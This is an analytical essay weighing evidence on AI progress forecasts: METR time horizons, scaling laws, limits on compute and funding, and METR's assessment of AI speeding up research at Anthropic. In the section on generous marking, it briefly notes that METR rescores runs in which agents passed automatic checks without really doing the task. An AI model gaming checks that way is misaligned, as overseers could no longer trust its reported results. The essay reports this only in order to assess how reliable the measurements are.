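Part of the mismatch comes from the method. METR found that occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Errors in the human times have a similar effect on estimates for the most capable models. METR also corrected for those errors and used a Weibull curve, on which the failure rate can change with the length of the task. This gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes. The ratio of the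 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rises from a tenth to nearly a fifth, still well short of a third.

On a curve with that ratio, the failure rate per hour falls as tasks get longer. An agent would succeed more than one time in six on tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with one in sixteen if the failure rate were constant. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than LeCun's formula suggests, and less often on long ones.

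The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for an AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that, across all the models they studied, every attempt had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts. If the attempts had been independent, with the chances of success that a curve like METR's predicts, that figure would have been only about 60%. This suggests that an agent usually fails because it can't do the task, rather than because of bad luck along the way.

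The choice of curve matters little for comparing models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tried both a constant failure rate and METR's logistic curve on a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and the two ranked the models in nearly the same order. METR also finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But the ratio between the two horizons affects the forecast dates. If the 80% horizon stays at a tenth of the 50% one, reaching 2,000 hours at 80% success takes another 3.3 doublings, which adds 12 months at the fast pace or 23 at the slow one. At the slow pace, that means early 2032, just too late for the claim.

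### Few long tasks and wide error bars

METR's measurements are least certain for the best models, which matter most. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that task set. Even for the earlier Opus 4.5, Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

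An error in the current task horizon affects a forecast much less than an error in the growth rate, which compounds over time. If today's horizon estimate is twice the true figure, the forecast date is too early by one doubling time, which is between 3.6 and seven months.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look shorter than they are and the doubling time could change, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test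 this.

### Whether an hour always means the same thing

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, raise a subtler problem with METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They instead fitted a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for an AI. Over most of the range the relation was close to METR's assumption, but between about two and 30 minutes it was nearly flat, so a half-hour task was hardly harder for an AI than a three-minute one. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both appear as tenfold jumps on METR's chart.

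This doesn't overturn the trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each AI's ability directly from which tasks it solved, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. The chart seems to track ability on these tasks quite well, even where its figures in hours are wrong.

Their criticism applies more strongly to the extrapolation. They see no reason to expect the same relation to hold for tasks longer than those in the set. If a year-long project is mostly a series of week-long problems of the same kind, an agent that can handle those problems might complete the project with little further improvement, and the horizon would rise sharply. But if year-long projects depend on early decisions whose consequences appear months later, each doubling could be much harder than the last. The horizon would then stall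 even if AI kept improving at the same rate.

### Practice and generous marking

Companies can train their models on tasks like METR's. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) noted that only 14 tasks fell in the range from one to four hours, which decided the rankings in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public and several were cybersecurity contests, so a company that trained its model on such contests could raise the model's score considerably, perhaps without meaning to.

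METR's own check gives this worry some support. METR has published about 15% of its tasks. Leaving these out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them, and the high scores appear legitimate. METR thinks this illustrates how much a few tasks can change the result.

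In reply to *How to game the METR plot*, a reader pointed out that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of data and similar trends in other sets of tasks, not on those few tasks. But the amount of practice has also grown over the years, so it could still explain part of the trend. The important question is whether the skills carry over to work for which nobody has built practice tasks.

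Automatic scoring may also overstate the models' abilities. A program can pass all its tests and still be hard to maintain. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. It also looks for runs in which an agent passed without really doing the task, and rescores them. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and come mostly from a single collection. METR agrees that they are "cleaner" than most paid work and says that agents do worse on messier tasks.

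These are good reasons not to assume that an agent with a 40-hour horizon can do a week of somebody's job. But they would mean that real growth is slower than measured growth only if the exaggeration had increased over time. If agents could handle tasks a tenth of the stated length in 2023 and can still handle a tenth today, the real horizon has doubled as often as the measured one.

### Ordinary work inside OpenAI and Google

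The writer Ramez Naam used the internal data from OpenAI and Google to measure the exaggeration. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's staff use coding agents, and Google's figures come from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam estimated METR's horizons for the same models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons for OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those for Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times too long.

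Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to mark them. He also records critics' replies that the index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible.

The reply about the index matters because Naam compares a measurement with a conversion, so any error in the conversion carries over into the ratio. But only a very large error could explain a factor of 33 by itself. The reply about Anthropic limits how far one can generalise, but it doesn't explain the gap for OpenAI's and Google's models. Naam complains, with some justification, that Anthropic hasn't published data that would settle the matter.

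Impossible tasks could explain more than they appear to, because an 80% horizon allows for few failures. If nobody could complete one task in five, no agent could have an 80% horizon. Tasks that agents can't yet do have the same effect. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Suppose that such tasks made up a quarter of the work and that agents were perfect at everything else. Their overall success rate would be 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 81%, and a slight decline on longer tasks would push it below 80%. Yet the same agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, so they can clearly do much more than a quarter of an hour's work.

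The two measures also time tasks differently. METR times people who are new to the problem, and it suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code may need far less time, so a job that takes 15 minutes at OpenAI could count as a much longer one on METR's scale.

Even with these allowances, a large gap probably remains. The table shows how much it would delay a 2,000-hour horizon, counting from December 2026.

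| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR-style tasks, 50% success) | 5.6 | August 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 hours (the same, 80% success, if a tenth as long) | 9.0 | August 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's internal work, 80% success) | 12.9 | October 2030 | Mid-2034 |

At the current pace, even OpenAI's low figure would reach a working year before the end of 2031, so the stronger part of Naam's argument is about the pace. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply. If it doubled only once a year, getting from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours would take almost 13 years. But four months is a short period, and people may give harder jobs to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. Another year of data showing the same slow growth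 would be one of the best arguments a sceptic could have.

### Curves that flatten

No exponential trend lasts forever, and many that looked exponential turned out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. On such a curve, growth slows as the horizon H approaches some ceiling L:

growth rate = r × (1 − H/L).

METR doesn't fit a curve of this kind because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because tiny differences in the early data lead to very different ceilings. Those are good reasons not to forecast with an S-curve, but they don't show that there is no ceiling. Suppose the ceiling, L, is 400 hours, or ten working weeks. When the horizon reaches 40 hours, growth has slowed by only a tenth, and the doubling time has gone from 3.6 months to four. METR's error bars are too wide for anyone to notice so small a change.

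In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) compared four shapes of growth, including steady doubling, one that speeds up and one that levels off. All four fitted the data equally well but gave very different forecasts. The horizon is forecast to reach 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033 with steady doubling, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 with the accelerating curve.

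So the same data are consistent with an accelerating trend. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Nobody should take an infinite horizon literally, but an agent that could notice and repair all its mistakes would have no particular task length at which it began to fail.

The trend could flatten because companies achieved the recent speed-up by greatly increasing the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning, and that share can't exceed 100%. Some forecasters therefore expected growth to return to its earlier, slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Unlike the remark that all exponentials end, this limit is a specific reason to expect a slowdown, and a shortage of chips or money would be another. But if task length went back to doubling every seven months, it would still reach 2,000 hours in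 2030. A sceptic needs a reason to expect growth to stop, or slow much more sharply, at task lengths between a week and a year.

### From software tasks to all cognitive work

The trend is strong evidence of rapid progress on self-contained software tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check. On these, AI has gone from handling work that takes humans seconds to work that takes them many hours, and the pace has increased. The gaps in METR's task set and the faults in its statistics are far from enough to explain this. The growth is unlikely to stop this month, and forecasts of a few more doublings in task length are reasonable.

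Extending the trend to all cognitive work requires assuming that abilities in other kinds of work will follow the same path soon enough. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, which gives this assumption some support. But ability levels differ enormously between kinds of work. Epoch AI notes that AI could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read, while it still failed at many computer tasks that people do in two minutes. If a field's horizon is a hundred times shorter, it needs 6.6 more doublings to reach the same length. That adds two years at the current pace and nearly four at the old one, if the field improves just as fast.

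Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, the time a task takes people only weakly predicts whether an AI will succeed. Such work may have no meaningful horizon to extrapolate. The trend is especially uninformative about judgment, where progress is hard to measure at all.

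A 2,000-hour task on METR's scale would also differ from a year in a job, because it would be one coherent problem that a capable newcomer could finish alone from written instructions. Most projects of that length involve colleagues who disagree and goals that change. The people METR compares AI with are skilled professionals rather than the best in their fields, so an AI that matches them half the time is still well short of being smarter than humans.

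AI can be much more capable in mathematics than in other work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is the kind of result one would expect from agents with a very long 50% horizon, though one success doesn't establish such a horizon. Yet Patel couldn't use the same company's model as his video editor.

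## Whether compute, data, power and money can keep growing

The trend in task length will continue only if its causes do, and much of it has come from a huge increase in inputs. Epoch AI estimates that since 2020 the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. Neither can grow that fast for long. A sceptic can therefore accept the rest of the argument but reject its premise about inputs, arguing either that more compute will stop making models better or that companies will run out of compute, data, power or money to add. People often call both "hitting a wall", but the evidence for each is quite different.

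### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law describes how a model's prediction error falls as developers enlarge the training run. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the cross-entropy loss. N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable connection strengths), and D is the number of pieces of text the network trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate by training many smaller models. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data, so enlarging only the model or only the data soon stops helping. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that an earlier law, which Jared Kaplan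 and colleagues published in 2020, had led them to recommend increasing model size faster than data.

The compute a training run needs is roughly proportional to N × D, the model's parameter count times the amount of training data. If developers divide compute well between model size and data, the reducible loss, L − E, falls as a power of compute. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published imply a larger exponent of about 0.15, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by nearly 30%, and about a hundred times halves it.

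The scaling law therefore predicts diminishing returns, and a disappointing model doesn't refute it. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online discussion, points out that the law would be false only if loss began to depend on compute differently. A shortage of compute or data could make the law useless, but it wouldn't make the law false.

The formula also does not relate a model's loss to what the model can do. This limits its use equally for predicting smarter-than-human agents and for ruling them out.

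### The wall of 2022 to 2025

Gary Marcus claimed in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. He argued that scaling laws were only observations, which might stop holding, and that they measured prediction rather than the comprehension AI needed. GPT-4 came out a year later and was far better than its predecessor. People made the claim again in late 2024, when news reports described OpenAI's next big pretraining run as a disappointment. OpenAI released the resulting model, GPT-4.5, in early 2025. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay by Toby Ord, notes that pretraining grew a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and another tenfold with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI then quietly retired.

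OpenAI's own figures show that the sceptics were partly right about pretraining. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.2 had hardly any advantage in pretraining over GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and from training done after pretraining.

But AI progressed a great deal in between. Companies turned to reinforcement learning and to letting models compute for longer before answering, both of which started at a very small scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for one version of DeepSeek's R1 took only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its first reasoning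 model, o1, and the next, o3. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability around the time reasoning models arrived. It did not speed up on the fourth, which allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools.

The "wall" was therefore a fairly good description of one method at one company, but it didn't predict well what AI would be able to do. Anyone who makes the argument again has to explain why companies won't once again find another way to use their compute.

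### Pretraining starts moving again

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the company's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses are averages of natural logarithms, so 0.91 is like choosing among e^0.91 ≈ 2.5 equally likely pieces of text, and 0.76 is like choosing among 2.1. The small drop may understate the improvement, because many pieces of code are trivial to predict and the remaining errors are probably concentrated where the work is hard.

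In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute should produce smaller and smaller drops in loss, so a sudden steepening requires a burst of compute, better methods or both.

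*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the most deflating explanation. OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described its March 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI caught up by fixing its problems, applying a backlog of ideas and using computers it already had, which a company can do only once.

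Averaging over the failure and the recovery gives a more cautious rate. The loss fell from 0.99 in late 2022 to 0.76 in autumn 2026, or about 0.06 a year, which is still almost three times the old pace. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the recent pace, a little over a year at the average pace, and more than three years at the old one.

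The measurement is also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it released GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the figures don't correct for this, they understate the earlier progress and exaggerate the break. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that pretraining kept improving but got less attention, and would like to see the losses plotted against compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from using more compute.

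Broader measures of ability also show no matching break. METR's researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how well they turn extra output into better results, though Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. The record is good evidence that pretraining still improves models, but much weaker evidence that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

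### Ord on reinforcement learning

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) makes the most careful case that gains from reinforcement learning, the alternative to pretraining, would soon run out too. It compares two of OpenAI's charts of o1's score on a school mathematics competition. Letting the model use 100 times as much compute when answering raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

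He then estimates how much more compute it would take to match a jump like GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that letting a model use 1,000 times the compute to answer gives a similar gain. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as that, so its compute would have to grow a millionfold.

Companies could afford tenfold increases in reinforcement learning while it used little compute compared with pretraining. Going from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises the total by less than a tenth. Once the two are equal, as xAI suggested they were for Grok 4 in July 2025, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. A further millionfold increase from there would use about five years of the world's electricity. Ord expected another jump or two from scaling reinforcement learning,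 and after that mostly gains from letting models think longer, which costs money at every use.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this but considers the data thin, because they are slopes read from a few points on OpenAI's charts. Methods have also improved. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, success rates followed an S-shaped curve as compute grew, and the training recipe changed the curve's steepness and where it levelled off. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. These models were far smaller than OpenAI's, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that such curves predict mathematics scores reliably only up to about twice the compute used to fit them. The curves are therefore too unreliable to support either an optimistic or a pessimistic forecast for a millionfold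 increase in compute.

The cost of relying on long answers also falls over time. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5–10 each year. On one set of hard mathematics problems, the number of output tokens OpenAI's models needed for the same score fell from 43 million to 5 million within eight months, and the cost fell threefold. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…* estimates that agents finish tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as tasks got longer. The outputs from an expensive first success can also be used to train a cheaper model.

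Ord was probably right that the phase of reinforcement learning that needed the least compute was ending. But his pessimistic conclusion also depended on pretraining having stalled, which is no longer true a year later.

### How far the inputs can grow

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 report by Epoch AI, estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 calculations would likely be possible by 2030, 10,000 times the roughly 2 × 10^25 used for GPT-4. The report projected that electricity would run short first, followed by chip-making capacity. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) again found growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy feasible through 2030. In November 2026, the group still thought the trends were set to continue until 2030.

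Computing capacity has grown quickly so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months. But bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion, a site of more than 1.5 gigawatts. Significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. Because of these lead times, investors have to commit money long before they know how good the next models will be.

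The leading companies have avoided some of these limits by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, a 20% share would grow to 80% within five years. If supply grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it by about mid-2029. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

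Money then becomes the hardest limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling compute every year would require spending to more than double annually, even as chips improve. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, about 15% of today's world output, which only an economy already transformed by AI could afford.

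Data may run short earlier. If the amount of training data, D, stops growing, the term B/D^β in the scaling law stops shrinking, however large the model becomes. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that limited natural text and slower growth in compute will both hold back pretraining after 2028. Developers can train on the same text repeatedly, use images and video, or have models generate their own training material, which works best where a computer can check the results. It is unclear how well generated material can replace new human text in other fields, and a sceptic could reasonably give that uncertainty considerable weight.

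Progress could continue despite these limits. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect it to stop suddenly in 2029, because even with flat spending, the stock of chips would grow for years, the chips would improve and researchers would keep training new models. But as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many improvements in method help only in large training runs. Slower growth in compute would therefore probably slow some of the research too, unless AI's own contribution made up for it.

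### Now or much later

A slowdown around 2030 would have much less effect than one might expect on the chance that smarter-than-human agents arrive by the end of 2031, because most of the growth would come before the slowdown.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each tenfold increase in training compute has a 10% chance of producing such agents if the earlier ones have not. At fivefold growth, compute gains about 0.7 of a factor of ten each year, so the yearly chance is

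1 − 0.9^0.7 ≈ 7%.

If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year after 2030, the yearly chance drops to just under 2%. The total chance by the end of 2031 is then 27%, and the next ten years add only 12 percentage points. The median date is 2052.

So a forecaster could say "probably not before 2050" and still give more than a 25% chance by 2031. If the chance were the same every year, a 2050 median would imply only about 13% by 2031. To get below the one-in-ten threshold in this example, the chance per tenfold increase in compute would have to be under about 3.5%. That estimate is defensible, but it is about how much additional compute would achieve, so an electricity shortage in the 2030s can't support it.

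The same reasoning poses a problem for people who are sure that smarter-than-human agents are close. If compute grows a thousandfold and these agents still haven't arrived, the period when they were most likely to arrive will have passed, and forecasters should push their dates back by decades rather than by another year or two.

### What a crash would change

AI may be a financial bubble, as many people who dismiss the whole subject say. Epoch AI says AI spending already takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits, so further growth depends on new revenue or borrowing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. That is a tenth of the industry's spending, though the comparison is a little unfair because the two companies use only part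 of the equipment this spending buys, and chips last for several years.

In a bubble, investors pay more than future profits will justify, but the product can still work. Competition could push the price of excellent AI down to the cost of running it, which would benefit customers but cause shareholders heavy losses. The Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, yet internet use kept growing each year.

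A crash could still delay smarter-than-human agents by cutting the money for compute. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guesses that a bubble might leave the models of 2031 with as little as a third of the compute in an optimistic projection, which is 200 to 400 times today's. If compute grows fivefold a year, that is a delay of about eight months. In the example above, this delay would reduce the chance by the end of 2031 from 27% to 23%.

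That guess may be too mild. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year at the start of 2028 and stayed there, the chance would be 14%, and someone who had started from 15% would end up at about 7%. A deep, early and lasting crash could therefore lead someone who accepts the claim to deny it, but a sceptic who relies on such a crash has to think it is likely, not just possible. A crash in 2030 would matter less because most of the growth would already have happened.

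The cause of a crash would matter too. A crash caused by rising interest rates or the failure of a heavily indebted data-centre company would reveal very little about what AI can do. If customers cancelled because agents still needed constant supervision, or because two generations of much more expensive models had hardly improved, that would be evidence that the remaining gap is wide. People would then have reason to lower their estimates even if the money came back the following year.

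## Whether AI speeds up its own development

Slower growth in compute would matter less if AI took over much of the research that produces better AI. The statistician I. J. Good described this process, known as recursive self-improvement, in 1965 and thought it would lead to an "intelligence explosion". For the next sixty years, people mostly had to argue about it without data. In November 2026 METR published an assessment from inside Anthropic, and within a week the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027.

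### The loop and what limits it

Developers improve models by using more compute and by improving software, which here includes training methods, data and network designs. When software efficiency doubles, a company needs half as much compute to get the same ability. It can then run twice as many AI systems doing research on the chips it already has, and their work raises efficiency again.

Any work that doesn't get faster holds the loop back. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work of research ten times faster and leaves the rest alone. The speed-up for the whole is then

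1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6.

If AI speeds up 80% of the work of AI development tenfold, the whole goes 3.6 times faster. The remaining fifth, perhaps waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run, then takes up 71% of the time. Even if the 80% took no time at all, the whole would go only five times faster. If AI speeds up 95% of the work tenfold, the whole goes 6.9 times faster, and at 99% it goes 9.2 times faster. Each additional percentage point of work sped up adds more than the one before, so modest early gains are poor evidence that later gains will be modest.

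The other limit is diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort per month is proportional to efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and progress accelerates until something else stops it. With r = 1 the pace is steady. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer and the explosion fizzles out.

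Smarter-than-human AI could arrive early even if r is not above 1, as an explosion would require. If progress runs at 1.4 times the old pace, the five years to the end of 2031 will bring as much progress as seven years did before. At twice the old pace, they will bring ten years' worth. Someone who thinks smarter-than-human AI is eight years away at the old pace can therefore still expect it after 2031 if the pace rises 1.4 times, but not if it doubles.

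### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

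The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

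Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The shape of the curve is also open to argument. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader refitted the graph as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A forecaster should extrapolate the slope but not the jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show a jump and no other change, but says that the unreleased models, which METR included, rule that out.

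METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't properly check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment almost entirely on the 80%, while there is some public evidence for the 1.9 figure, though not much.

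METR has a record of disagreeing with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the true figure exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

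Anthropic has reasons both to understate and to overstate how much AI speeds up its progress. Its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress, which is a reason to report a number just below two, but it is also preparing to sell shares, which is a reason to report a high one. Early in November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes this statement and concludes from METR's findings that the company seems to have crossed the threshold already.

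### From a doubled pace to 2027

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used METR's figures to estimate that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This 70% speed-up is roughly four-fifths of a 90% speed-up. The estimate surprised them because three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

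They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive. "Research taste" in the table means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
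| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The full model simulates many possible futures under different assumptions about how automation feeds back into progress. When the forecasters also required runs to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. Weighing everything, they all expect SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give TED-AI, the smarter-than-human agent in the claim, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given SAR a 50% chance before 2029.

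The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they mostly draw on the same few measurements from one company. The February date is also doubtful because, when a model gives an event less than a 4% chance, the runs in which it happens are extreme ones that naturally reach SAR soon afterwards. A forecaster could instead conclude that the measurement was too high. Suppose METR's finding is five times as likely if the true speed-up is at least 1.7 as it is if the speed-up is smaller. Starting from 4%, the probability of a speed-up that large rises only to 17%.

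Lifland and colleagues accept that their old model was wrong but could not firmly establish why, so that 4% isn't very reliable either. The straight-line methods don't depend on it. Whether SAR arrives in early 2027 or late 2028 also matters fairly little for the claim about 2031. It matters more whether AI causes most of the speed-up, because only the part caused by AI leads to further speed-up.

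### How fast the researchers would have to be

Cotra explains that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, because progress also comes from growth in training compute. If software normally accounts for two-thirds of progress and training compute keeps growing as usual, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast for overall progress to double (1/3 + 2/3 × 2.5 = 2).

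Software progress in turn needs both researchers and compute for their experiments. If the two matter about equally, the researchers' speed-up has to be roughly the square of the software speed-up, and Cotra puts the researchers' figure at between four and nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that researchers must now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI, as if they had ten days for each day that passes. Anthropic's staff reported a similar speed-up, of about 12 times, in informal polls on the company's chat system.

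Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doesn't believe that AI speeds up researchers sevenfold. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings and shown that such a speed-up would be enough to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. Later he worked out that it would also mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up its best models. He doubts that the researchers would agree.

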